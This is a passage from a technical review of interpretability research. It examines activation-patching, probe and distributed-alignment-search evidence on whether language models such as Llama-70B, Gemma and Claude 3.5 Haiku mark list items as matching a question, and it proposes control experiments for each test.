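Wong and colleagues conclude that the direction is tied to the option's letter, because the patch worked when they matched options by letter and mostly failed when they matched them by text. A flag would explain this pattern more simply. Suppose the source prompt has "white" as option A and "grey" as option B, the destination prompt reverses them, and "white" is correct in both. Matching by text copies the state after "white" to the state after "white". Both states carry a yes, so the patch leaves the flag unchanged and should have no effect. Matching by letter copies the yes from "white" to "grey" and the no from "grey" to "white", which should switch the answer.

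On this reading, the scores of 0.870 and 0.747 for Llama are good evidence that something like a flag or winner mark affects the answer. The effect in Qwen is weaker, restoring less than half of the logit. The −0.281 for Llama is harder to explain, because a flag that stayed the same should not have lowered the source answer's logit. Wong and colleagues also do not report patches along random directions, which Elazar and colleagues and Ding and Zhang used to rule out general damage. Patching a single direction can also produce misleading effects.

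Tests that replace an item's entire state can mislead. When Wong and colleagues exchanged the letters and matched options by text, the whole-vector patch scored 1.02 in Llama even though the flag could not have changed. The inserted vector presumably carried the option's old letter. Items in a test for flags should therefore have no letters, or the same letters in both prompts.

By contrast, patching the probes for the winning option had a negligible effect at the line break after the last option, where these probes could read the winner's place. The effect rose sharply only at the final opening bracket. No effect is expected at the line break when the prompts differ only in their letters, since the winner's place is the same in both. But patching there also did almost nothing when the texts had changed places and the winner's place was different. The models may not use the record of the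 winner at that line break, or they may recompute the winner from the individual options, whose states this patch did not change.

### Correct-answer features in Claude

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approached the question from the attention heads. They worked at Anthropic with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used sparse autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. If the vectors behind a query and a key are each a sum of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

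attention score = sum over *i* and *j* of *a<sub>i</sub>* *b<sub>j</sub>* (*u<sub>i</sub>* · *Wv<sub>j</sub>*) + bias and error terms

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>* are the strength and direction of feature *i* at the receiving token, and *b<sub>j</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are those of feature *j* at the supplying token. *W* combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which features made the head attend to a particular place.

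Kamath and colleagues analysed one question, "In what year did World War II end?", with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A fairly small group of heads carried the letter B to the end of the prompt. These heads attended to the 1945 option largely because of features that the researchers labelled "correct answer". Part of this attention came from a constant term in the query, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context. The tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. This matches how the eager route should work.

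To test the mechanism, they weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B and added them to the keys of option A or C. They report that this changed the model's answer. The tokens they altered ran from one option's text to the start of the next option's text, so the signal could lie in the option itself, the line break or the following letter. Wong and colleagues also saw signs of such a signal in the following letter. In their plots of the main directions of variation, the vectors at an option's letter differed depending on whether the previous option was correct.

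Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model computed the "correct answer" features, but another of their examples suggests how a model might check an answer. When they asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, some attention heads at "yellow" attended to "banana" if the color fit the fruit, and other heads did so if it didn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries switched the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Heads like these at a list item could compare it with an earlier question and produce a match flag.

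The World War II example has the same limitation as the probes of Wong and colleagues, because the correct option was also the one the model chose. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, separated correctness from the model's choice using 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. But in about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. The feature therefore could not have been simply marking the option the model was about to choose.

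That is better evidence against a winner mark than the probe results are, though Goel and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The feature was also less active on correct options when the harmful statement was present, which suggests a graded score more than a fixed yes or no. Since each question had only one correct option, the experiment does not show whether two correct options would both activate the feature.

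## Erasing and planting the flag by replacing whole item states

The main evidence that Llama-70B uses match flags comes from two experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues. In the first, they erased whatever each item had gained from the question and counted how many answers the model then got wrong. In the second, they planted a flag on an item that didn't answer either question and checked whether the model named it. Both experiments replace an item's hidden vectors completely at every layer, so they don't depend on a probe having found the right direction.

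### Erasing the flags

For the fruit question, the erasure goes like this:

1. The model reads a neutral text that contains the word "Cherry" but sets no condition. The experimenter saves the vectors at the tokens of "Cherry", at every layer.
2. The experimenter does the same for Shirt, Pen, Ambulance and Drum.
3. The model reads the fruit question and the list, while the experimenter overwrites the vectors of all five items with the neutral ones. The question, the commas, "Answer" and the colon compute their vectors as usual.
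4. The experimenter checks whether the model still answers "Cherry".

Sen Sharma and colleagues did this on 512 single-match prompts in each order, all of which the model answered correctly without the patch. With the patch, accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first and to 96.06% when it came last.

After erasure, the items in a question-first prompt represent their words but contain nothing about the question, like the items in a question-last prompt. If the model compared items with the question only at the end, and did so equally well in both orders, erasure should reduce performance by about the same amount in both. It reduced performance by 54 percentage points when the question came first and by 4 when it came last. When the question comes first, the model evidently depends on something that the items gain from the earlier text.

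The neutral states also lack other information, such as an item's place in the list and the words around it. Losing this information cannot explain the difference, because the question-last prompts lost it too and the model did almost as well without it. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that Llama-70B uses little context to work out what each item means when the question comes last.

The drop in accuracy could still come from losing something other than a flag, such as a copy of the word "fruit" or a fact that the question led the model to recall. To check for recalled facts, the experimenter could replace the neutral text with a list that follows the line "Recall what kind of object each of these is:". The saved states would then contain the kind of object but no match flag. If accuracy stayed near 46%, losing recalled facts would not explain the drop. If it rose to 90%, most of the original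 drop would not have come from losing flags.

### The answers that survived

An accuracy of 46% is far above chance, which is about 20% for a list of five. Suppose the model still solves a share *s* of the prompts properly and guesses evenly on the rest. Then

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 5 = 0.461

which gives *s* ≈ 0.33. On that assumption, the model could still find the answer in about a third of the prompts after losing everything the items had gained from the question.

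At the end of the prompt, the model may have compared the items with the question, since the filter heads' queries still contain some of the predicate in question-first prompts. Such a weak query could plausibly find the right item in a third of the prompts.

The commas are another possible source of the match information. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced only the states at the items' tokens, so the model could still recompute at each comma whether an item matched.

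Two additions to the experiment would help distinguish these explanations. First, the experimenter could disable the filter heads during erasure. If accuracy then fell to about 20%, the answers that had stayed correct under erasure alone would depend on those heads. Second, the experimenter could also replace the vectors at the commas with ones saved from the same list without any question before it. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that verdicts are stored at the commas. If neither addition had much effect alone, the experimenter would have to try both together, since either source might be enough to keep the answers correct.

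### Planting a flag on "Drum"

Erasing the flag shows what the model can no longer do without it, but many kinds of damage can make a model fail. Planting the flag is a more demanding test because the flag hypothesis has to predict which item the model will name. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this test their most decisive evidence.

Suppose the destination prompt asks for a vehicle, so its normal answer is "Ambulance", and the source prompt asks for a fruit, so its normal answer is "Cherry". Both prompts put the question before the usual list. The experimenter wants "Drum" to be the only item with a flag.

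1. Run the fruit prompt. Save the vectors at the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, at one layer.
2. Run a prompt that asks for a musical instrument. Save the vectors of "Drum" at every layer.
3. For each of the other four items, run a prompt with a question that the item fails, and save that item's vectors at every layer.
4. Run the vehicle prompt. Insert the saved vectors of all five items at every layer, and the saved vectors of the last two tokens at their one layer.
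5. Record the logits of the items, then repeat the test with a different layer for the last two tokens.

The list and its order are the same in every prompt. The questions in steps 2 and 3 must not be the fruit or vehicle question, and each item gets a different one. One possible assignment is:

| Item | Question that supplies its states | Does the item fit? | Does another item fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
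| Cherry | "Which is a piece of furniture?" | no | no |
| Shirt | "Which is a stationery item?" | no | yes, Pen |
| Pen | "Which is a piece of clothing?" | no | yes, Shirt |
| Ambulance | "Which is a kitchen appliance?" | no | no |
| Drum | "Which is a musical instrument?" | yes | no |

If the model looks for a flagged item, it should answer "Drum". If it compares the items with the vehicle question when it answers, it should still say "Ambulance", because the inserted state represents an ambulance whichever question came before it. If the last two tokens carry over a decision already made in the source run, it should answer "Cherry".

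An answer of "cherry" would be hard to interpret, because a copied predicate or order ID would also produce it when both prompts have the same list. "Drum" is much clearer evidence, since it isn't the normal answer to either prompt.

### Results by layer and question order

With the question first, the planted item had the highest logit when Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the item states and patched the last two tokens at an early layer. Compared with patching the last two tokens alone, adding the new item states made the planted item and the destination answer almost swap places in the scores. When they patched the last two tokens at a late layer instead, the model gave the source answer. In the running example, the answer would be "Drum" for early layers and "Cherry" for late ones.

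With the question last, adding the item states made almost no difference, as the causal mask requires. A more informative control would insert item states from question-first prompts into a question-last prompt about vehicles, because these states would differ from the ones they replace. If the model still answered "Ambulance", that would show that the inserted states do not always attract the answer.

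Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran the planting test on Gemma-27B in both question orders, but they did not report an erasure test for that model. They again plot the planting results as logit curves, and they say that their Gemma findings mostly align with those for Llama-70B. The Gemma results make it less likely that the planting effect is peculiar to Llama-70B, but the researchers give no number for comparing its strength in the two models.

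The early-layer result depends very little on the patch at the last two tokens. The vectors for "Answer" and the colon are identical in the fruit and vehicle prompts when they enter the first layer, and they can differ only after attention heads bring in information from the question or the list. In the earlier experiment with different lists, patching these tokens at about layers 30 to 55 raised the score of the item that fitted the source question. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that patching early layers transfers the predicate, but with the last-token patch alone, the model evidently still favoured the destination answer in those layers.

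The early-layer test is therefore close to a simpler experiment in which the prompt asks for a vehicle and only the five item states are replaced. "Drum" is still a striking answer, because the question contains the word "vehicle" and the state of "Ambulance" still represents an ambulance, so the model had the information it needed to answer correctly.

However, this result doesn't support the stronger claim by Sen Sharma and colleagues that the model ignores both the source and the destination predicate. At the earliest layers, the source predicate has hardly reached the last two tokens, so there is little to ignore. The middle layers provide a better test because a fruit predicate in those tokens would compete with the planted flag. According to the main text, the model picks the planted item in "early-to-middle layers", but the appendix and a figure caption mention only early layers. The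 layer at which the answer changes from "Drum" to "Cherry" would show how far into the middle layers the flag overrides the fruit predicate.

Running the item replacement without the last-token patch would give the cleanest measure of the flag's effect, and would produce one result instead of a curve over 80 layers. The last-token patch could then be a separate test of whether a flag can override another predicate.

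### How often the planted item wins

Sen Sharma and colleagues write that the model "consistently" selects the planted item, but they give only logit curves and no success rate. They use the same word on their project website, again without a number, and their conference slides show the design but no rate. The README for their published code describes only the script for finding filter heads, so it has no numbers and no ready command for repeating the planting test.

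An average logit can hide many failures. Suppose "Drum" beats "Ambulance" by 8 logits in 60% of the prompts and loses to it by 4 in the other 40%. The average lead is

0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2 logits

A curve of the averages would show "Drum" well ahead at every layer where this happened, even though planting failed in 40% of prompts. The curves support a large average effect, but they can't show whether the planted item wins in 60% of prompts or in nearly all of them.

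This gap is unusual for the paper, because Sen Sharma and colleagues give success rates for copying the filter heads' queries and for swapping their keys. The same score would work here, and breaking it down by predicate would show whether planting the flag works equally well for instruments, animals and clothing.

### What else the planted state contains

*Beyond the Training Horizon (2026)*, which uses similar swaps to study models that apply the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole vector may transfer several properties at once, such as meaning, the stage a computation has reached, and other information from the context. The planted state of "Drum" may therefore contain a copy of "musical instrument" or a graded score instead of a simple yes.

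Using different questions for the other items helps distinguish a match flag from one version of the copied predicate, in which the model collects the categories from all the item states and then looks for an item that fits any of them. With the assignment in the table above, the categories are furniture, stationery, clothing, kitchen appliance and musical instrument. Shirt, Pen and Drum each fit one of these, so this process should not clearly favor "Drum", whereas a match flag would.

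But this safeguard depends on which questions the experimenter chooses. In their slides, Sen Sharma and colleagues use the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". They plant Monkey from a question about animals and take Watch from a question about furniture, which matches nothing in the list. If all the unflagged items come from questions that match nothing in the list, only the planted item fits any of the collected categories, so a copied predicate leads to the same answer as a flag.

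In another version, which is harder to exclude, the model could store the requested category next to each word's meaning and compare the two inside each item state at the end. The state for Drum would contain "drum" and "musical instrument", which agree, while the state for Ambulance would contain "ambulance" and "kitchen appliance", which don't. The result would be "Drum" for every choice of questions. Distinguishing this explanation from a stored match flag requires a patch that moves only part of the vector.

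The experimenter also has to check that the model does not choose an item merely because its state came from another run. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment (2026)* includes a control for a similar problem. Its experiments patch states from runs with correct answers into runs that produce a false one. The control instead patches in a state from a different run that gave a false answer to the same prompt. If this patch also corrected the answer, the effect would come from inserting any new state, not specifically a correct one.

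The equivalent control for the planting test takes all five item states from another vehicle prompt. That prompt must be worded differently, such as "Find the vehicle in this list" instead of "Which of these is a vehicle?", because with identical wording the patch would change nothing. The new states come from a different run, but Ambulance is still the match, so if the model relies on a flag, it should still answer "Ambulance". If it answered "Drum", or if the logit of "Drum" rose nearly as much as in the planting test, the original result would be poor evidence for a flag. If the logit of "Ambulance" fell without changing the answer, the drop would provide an estimate of how much damage the replacement does.

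### Item states with different histories

When the experimenter takes each item from a different prompt, the inserted states may describe histories that could not have occurred together. In the assignment above, Pen comes from a run about clothing, in which Shirt had already matched. Pen does not match, but its state may record that the model has seen a match. Ambulance comes from a run about kitchen appliances, in which nothing matched.

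If the model keeps a running note, with 1 meaning that a match has appeared so far, the five states contain

0, 0, 1, 0, 1

In a normal run, the note can never return from 1 to 0, so the mixture makes the run unnatural. But it can help separate two explanations, because a model that looks for the first 1 would answer "Pen", while a model with match flags would answer "Drum". A success rate for prompts of exactly this kind would be especially useful.

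The simplest way to give the items a consistent history is to take all five item states from the instrument prompt. Drum is the only one of the five that matches that prompt's question, and each state follows from the same earlier text. However, all five states may then contain a copy of "musical instrument". The table shows what several explanations predict for each design.

| Where the item states come from | Match flag | Running note | Categories collected from all items | Late comparison with the vehicle question |
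|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed questions in the earlier table | Drum | Pen | Shirt, Pen or Drum | Ambulance |
| Questions that no item fits, except for Drum | Drum | Drum | Drum | Ambulance |
| The instrument question for all five items | Drum | Drum | Drum | Ambulance |

The first row separates more explanations than the last, but a failure there could result from the impossible history. The last row avoids that history, but a success there could come from a copied category. If the model answered "Drum" almost equally often in both rows, neither a running note nor a collected category would convincingly explain the result. Sen Sharma and colleagues require only that each unflagged item fail the question it comes from, so their prompts could include cases from both of the first two rows.

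Software can help to detect unnatural states. *reward-lens* compares a patched vector *a* with vectors from normal runs by calculating

*D* = √((*a* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> (*a* − *μ*))

where *μ* is the average of the normal vectors and *Σ* describes how they vary together. The distance is large when *a* is unusual compared with that variation. By default, the library flags vectors with *D* above 2. It treats a flagged vector as a possible cause of a false result if the patch effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score.

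The planting test needs a different threshold and more places to measure *D*. Each inserted item state comes from a normal run, so it may look ordinary by itself even when the combination is impossible. The experimenter should therefore also measure *D* at tokens that compute their vectors from the combination, such as the colon. With the formula as written, an ordinary vector of *d* numbers has a distance of roughly √*d*. This is about 90 for a Llama-70B vector, which has 8,192 numbers, so a threshold of 2 would mark almost every vector as abnormal. A better threshold would come from normal runs that the experimenter did not use to estimate *μ* and *Σ*.

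### Planting no flags, or two

The planting test removes the supposed flag from Ambulance and adds one to Drum, and both changes favour "Drum". Testing them separately would show how much each contributes. In all four conditions below, the states of Cherry, Shirt and Pen come from questions that no item in the list fits.

| States of Ambulance | States of Drum | Flags on Ambulance and Drum | Prediction if the model relies only on flags |
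|---|---|---|---|
| from the vehicle question | from the vehicle question | yes, no | Ambulance |
| from the kitchen question | from the vehicle question | no, no | no clear choice |
| from the vehicle question | from the instrument question | yes, yes | Ambulance or Drum |
| from the kitchen question | from the instrument question | no, yes | Drum |

The second and fourth conditions differ only in the states of "Drum", so subtracting its logit in the second from its logit in the fourth measures the effect of changing that one item. If "Drum" already scores well in the second condition, the model may be choosing it because it comes last or because the patch has damaged the other items. Moving the planted item through all five positions would help check whether its position is the reason.

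In the condition without flags, each item's state may contain a "no", whereas the neutral states in the erasure test lack a verdict. If the model answers "Ambulance" about as often as it answered correctly after erasure, a stored "no" and a missing verdict have similar effects. If it almost never answers "Ambulance", the stored "no" may prevent the model from choosing an item. If it still answers "Ambulance" nearly every time, it must have another way to identify the vehicle, such as a late comparison or a verdict at the comma.

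Planting two flags tests how the model uses them. For example, the destination prompt could ask "how many vehicles are in this list?" Shirt's states would come from a run that asks "how many pieces of clothing?" and Drum's from one that asks "how many musical instruments?", while the other items' states would come from counting questions that no item fits. A model that adds up flags should answer "Two". A model that reads a running count at the last item should answer "One", because Drum was the first match in its original run. A late comparison would also give "One", because the list contains one vehicle. Only "Two" would therefore clearly favour flags.

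Planting two flags from single-match prompts cannot distinguish a match flag from a winner mark, because both planted items were also the answers in their original runs. The experimenter needs an item that matched but did not win. To get one, the experimenter replaces Cherry with Flute, so the list is "Flute, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Drum", and asks for the first vehicle. The states of Drum come from a prompt that asks for the first musical instrument, where the answer is "Flute". The states of each other item come from a prompt that asks for a category the item does not belong to. If the model uses match flags, it should answer "Drum". If it uses winner marks, planting should not make "Drum" the answer, because no item has a winner mark.

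### Replacing only the separators

Sen Sharma and colleagues left the separators unpatched in the planting test too, so the comma after Ambulance could store a new "yes" flag, and the punctuation after Drum could pick up the planted flag.

The planted item still had the highest average logit at early layers, so any new verdict for Ambulance was usually too weak to cancel the effect. But the result doesn't show where the answer position got its information. It may have read the state of "Drum" directly, or a copy of the flag in the punctuation after it.

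To locate the information, the experimenter could patch only the separators, taking their states from the same prompts as before. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' example question-first prompts, the list ends with a full stop, so the full stop after "Drum" counts as its separator. If the answer changes to "Drum", the separators alone can direct the choice. If it stays "Ambulance", the items may be the only important location, or their unchanged states may outweigh the patched separators.

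Blocking attention can help with the second case. The experimenter would plant Drum's item states as before but prevent the last two tokens from attending to the separators. If "Drum" still wins, the model does not need a copy of the flag in the punctuation. If it does not, the experimenter should apply the same block to unpatched vehicle prompts. If the model fails there too, it may depend on the punctuation for some other reason, such as finding where one item ends and the next begins.

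## Narrowing the patch from the item state to the flag

Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in whole item states, which carry the word's meaning, position and context along with any flag. To support a claim about a two-valued flag, a patch must change the match result and leave the rest of the item state as it was in the destination run.

### Finding a direction by averaging

If the flag lies along one direction in the hidden vectors, the patch only has to transfer one number. The simplest way to look for that direction is to compare an item with itself:

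1. Put Drum in fifth place, ask a question that it passes, and save its vector at one layer.
2. Keep the list the same, ask a question that Drum fails, and save its vector at the same layer.
3. Repeat this with many items, places and questions.
4. Subtract the average failing vector from the average passing vector, and divide the result by its length. This gives a direction *w* of length 1.

With Drum alone, the difference could simply mean "the question asked for an instrument". The balanced set of five questions suggested for probes, in which each item passes exactly one, removes this problem. With all five items saved for each question, 5 of the 25 states pass and 20 fail. If each state is a sum,

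*h* = item part + question part + *m* · *f*, where *m* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise,

then each item supplies a fifth of the passing states and a fifth of the failing ones, and so does each question. The item parts and question parts cancel in the subtraction, which leaves *f*. If the states contained only "drum" and "musical instrument" side by side, for a later comparison, the difference would be zero. Whole-state planting could not exclude that explanation.

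Real states are not exact sums. A question about instruments may strengthen the musical sense of "drum" over the oil-barrel sense, and other questions may have similar effects on words related to them. Near misses help separate this effect from the match flag. For example, "drum" is closely related to the question "which is a stringed instrument?" but is not a correct answer.

The choice of list can remove other rivals. In "Cherry, Shirt, Coat, Ambulance, Peach", Peach matches the question "what is the first fruit?" but not "what is the first piece of clothing?". The answers are Cherry and Shirt, so Peach has no winner mark in either run. After the model reads Peach, a running note would be 1 and a running count would be 2 in both runs. The difference between the two states of "Peach" should therefore contain the match result but none of these three signals.

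### Patching one number

The patch uses the formula that Wong and colleagues applied to their probe direction:

*h′* = *h* + *w*(*w* · *h*<sub>source</sub> − *w* · *h*)

Suppose hidden vectors have three numbers, and the average is (5, 6, 2) for passing states and (2, 2, 2) for failing states. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so *w* = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The destination prompt asks for a vehicle, and its state of "Drum" is (1, 3, 7). The source prompt asks for an instrument, and its state is (8, 4, 1). Their scores along *w* are

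destination: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3

source: 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8

The patch adds 5*w*, or (3, 4, 0), and produces (4, 7, 7). This vector has a score of 8, the same as the source. It still equals the destination vector in every direction perpendicular to *w*, so the third number remains 7.

Patching one layer may not be enough. The vehicle question is still in the prompt, so later layers could evaluate Drum again and restore the "no". The experimenter can find a separate *w* for each layer and patch every layer, at both the item and the comma after it. If the answer changes only when the patch covers many layers, the model probably keeps updating the flag.

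### Learning the direction from the answers

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the direction by its effect on the output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the method as a change of coordinates. An invertible matrix *R* turns the hidden vector into new coordinates, and the patch copies some of them from the source:

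*h′* = *R*<sup>−1</sup>((*I* − *D*)*Rh* + *DRh*<sub>source</sub>)

*I* is the identity matrix, and *D* has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. If *R* is a rotation and *D* selects one coordinate, the patch is the same as before, with *w* as the corresponding row of *R*.

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *R*. For each pair of prompts, the causal model supplies the answer that should follow the swap, and training minimises

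loss = −average of log(probability of that answer after the patch)

The prompt pairs have to distinguish a patch that changes a flag from one that copies the source answer. For the list "Ambulance, Shirt, Cherry, Pen, Bus", the destination prompt could ask for the first vehicle and the source prompt for the first fruit. If the patch changes only the flag on "Ambulance" from 1 to 0, the model should answer "Bus". If it copies the source answer, the model should answer "Cherry". Training should also include swaps that ought to change nothing, such as replacing a "no" for Drum with another "no".

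A two-valued variable may need more than one direction. A variant called Boundless DAS learns how many coordinates to copy as well as which ones.

### MIB on multiple-choice questions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares DAS with several alternatives. One of its tasks uses questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. For this task, the paper proposes a causal model that first determines the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter.

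To separate the correct option's place from its letter, they changed both the order of the options and the letters. Suppose the correct option is third in the source prompt. If the patch transfers the place, the model should give the letter of the destination's third option, but if it transfers the letter, the model should give the source's letter wherever it now stands. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

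| Method | Letter, Gemma-2 2B | Letter, Llama-3.1 8B | Place, Gemma-2 2B | Place, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (100) | 90 (99) | 79 (96) | 78 (93) |
| Selected single dimensions | 89 (100) | 85 (98) | 56 (76) | 57 (66) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 76 (89) | 74 (99) | 48 (57) | 56 (66) |
| Whole vector | 62 (100) | 74 (100) | 43 (69) | 49 (69) |

Patching the whole vector transferred the letter perfectly at one layer, but its best score for the place was 69%. DAS reached 96% and 93% because it could move the place without the letter. The flag test similarly needs to move the flag without the rest of the item state. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than single dimensions of the hidden vector, so an autoencoder feature labelled "match" is not obviously a better starting point than a learned direction.

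Mueller and colleagues did not test for match flags. Their causal model takes the position of the correct option as given and does not specify how the language model finds it. They patched the last token and the token of the correct letter, but a test for flags has to cover every option.

Their arithmetic task includes a variable that is more like a flag because it has only two values. It records whether the ones digits of a sum produce a carry. For this variable, DAS averaged 31% in Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance, and 52% in Llama. Evidently, DAS can fail even though it trains the direction for this purpose. But a failed search would not prove that the model has no flag, since the model might store it in another place or form.

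### Testing for a general flag

Like a probe, the direction needs to be tested on unseen predicates. The experimenter can learn *w* from questions about fruit, vehicles and clothing, then use the same *w* to patch prompts about instruments and animals. If the flag is general, the patch should work almost as well on the new predicates.

Adding the direction to "Drum" in a vehicle prompt should raise Drum's logit, and subtracting it from "Ambulance" should lower Ambulance's. As in whole-state planting, the experimenter should patch the two items separately.

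Patching along a random direction is the usual control, but it can be a weak one. If the source and destination states in Llama-70B differ by a vector of length 40, the component of that vector along a random direction in the 8,192-dimensional space typically has a length of only about 40 / √8,192 ≈ 0.44. The patch then hardly changes the state, so it would probably fail even if the model were easy to disturb. A fairer control is to add a random vector as long as the shift along *w*. Another is to recompute the mean difference after shuffling the pass and fail labels, then scale it to the same length.

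The remaining subspace provides the opposite control. Here the experimenter inserts the whole source state but restores the destination's value along *w*:

*h″* = *h*<sub>source</sub> − *w*(*w* · *h*<sub>source</sub> − *w* · *h*)

In the example, this turns (8, 4, 1) into (5, 0, 1), whose score is 3, the same as the destination's. If *w* contains the whole flag, this patch should not make the model answer "Drum". If the model still answers "Drum", part of the flag lies elsewhere in the vector.

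The experimenter removes the flag from Ambulance and plants flags in Shirt and Drum by setting both to the same value along *w*. Over many prompts, with the items in every order, the model should choose Shirt and Drum about equally often. A consistent preference for Drum would mean that something besides the planted value affects the choice.

Intermediate values can test whether the flag is two-valued. In the example, failing states average 2.8 along *w* and passing states average 7.8. The experimenter can set Drum's value along *w* to 2.8, 4.05, 5.3, 6.55 and 7.8, and record Drum's logit minus Ambulance's each time. Results like −8, −8, −7, 7, 8 would suggest a step, whereas −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 would suggest a graded score. But the softmax in attention can turn a graded input into something close to a step. A sharp switch therefore shows how the model responds to the stored value, which could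 still be graded.

Natural variation is a better guide, because a model with a two-valued flag might never produce 5.3 on its own. If "Olive" normally scores 5 and "Cherry" 8, the experimenter can give Cherry Olive's score. Grant and colleagues define a related property, calling a subspace *behaviourally binary* if only the sign of its values affects what happens later. With the zero point moved to 4, both 5 and 8 are positive, so swapping them in such a subspace should leave the answer and its logits unchanged.

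### How a dormant pathway can mislead

Patching a direction can change the answer even if the model never uses that direction in normal runs. Suppose that the state of "Drum" has two numbers. The first records whether Drum matches, with 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, although later layers would raise Drum's logit if it were positive.

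Now patch along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1) / √2, from a passing state (1, 0) into a failing state (−1, 0):

source score − destination score = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2

patched state = (−1, 0) + √2 · *v* = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so Drum's logit rises. Patching the first number alone would have no effect because nothing reads it, and patching the second alone would only replace 0 with 0. Patching in the whole source state, (1, 0), would therefore have no effect either. Only the diagonal patch works, because it uses variation in the first number to change the second.

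Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first kind of direction *causally disconnected* and the second kind *dormant*. Their toy network adds a third number, which carries the input to the output. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which makes it equal to *x*. Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Replacing the third number with 5 would have given the same output.

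They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the kind of sentence about John and Mary that Zhang and Nanda used. The variable they looked for was whether the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, comes first or second. At the last token, they used DAS to learn one direction inside the feedforward network of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. In each table cell, the first number is the average share of the correct name's logit lead that the patch removed, and the second is the share of answers that switched.

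| Patch | Inside the feedforward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |
| Whole vector | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |

Inside the feedforward network, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, which the network's output weights map to zero. This part can be large because the network has 3,072 hidden numbers but writes to a residual stream of only 768, so the output weights map at least three quarters of the independent directions to zero. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference.

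They tested the directions on names, objects and sentence templates absent from the training data, so overfitting does not explain the result. They even found an effective direction after replacing the feedforward weights with random numbers. A supposed flag direction could therefore work on unseen predicates and still depend on a dormant pathway.

They recommend searching in the residual stream because every update to a token must pass through it. This safeguard is weaker for list items than for the last token, because attention heads at the colon can read "Drum" at many layers. A patch at layer 40 does not affect what heads at layer 30 have already read.

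The residual stream also has no direction that all later components ignore. Makelov and colleagues therefore kept the part of their direction that could affect the queries of three heads known to select the name. To run the corresponding check for a match flag, the experimenter would identify the heads that attend to the matching item, keep only the part of *w* that affects their keys, and see whether the patch still works.

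### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and reject the word "illusion". They also argue that the check for a disconnected part can rule out a good direction.

Their example is the toy network's third number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the real pathway. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along this part from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check would classify the real pathway as an illusion.

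The vector used in this calculation, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than the length of 1 that the patch formula requires. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but here it does the opposite. Their doubt about the check is still justified here, because the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and the check reduces both candidates to that direction. The check is more informative in a real layer, which has many outputs.

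Their objections to the experiments are stronger. It looks to them as if the search failed, because the direction it found switches only 4.2% of answers, while DAS has reached about 85% in their own work. They also show how a small gap between the names can inflate the share of the logit lead that a patch removes. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of that name's lead, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three contributions of this size could together switch the answer.

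Makelov and colleagues also trained directions to change facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, training each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source answer, so its success gives no evidence about how the model recalls facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, the learned direction switched 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% inside the feedforward network. They disagree about what the small effect means. Makelov and colleagues accept that the feedforward network might contain two pathways that normally cancel out, and that the patch might disturb only one of them. They think this unlikely because a similar direction should exist in almost every feedforward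 network between two communicating components, whether or not it has a role in the task.

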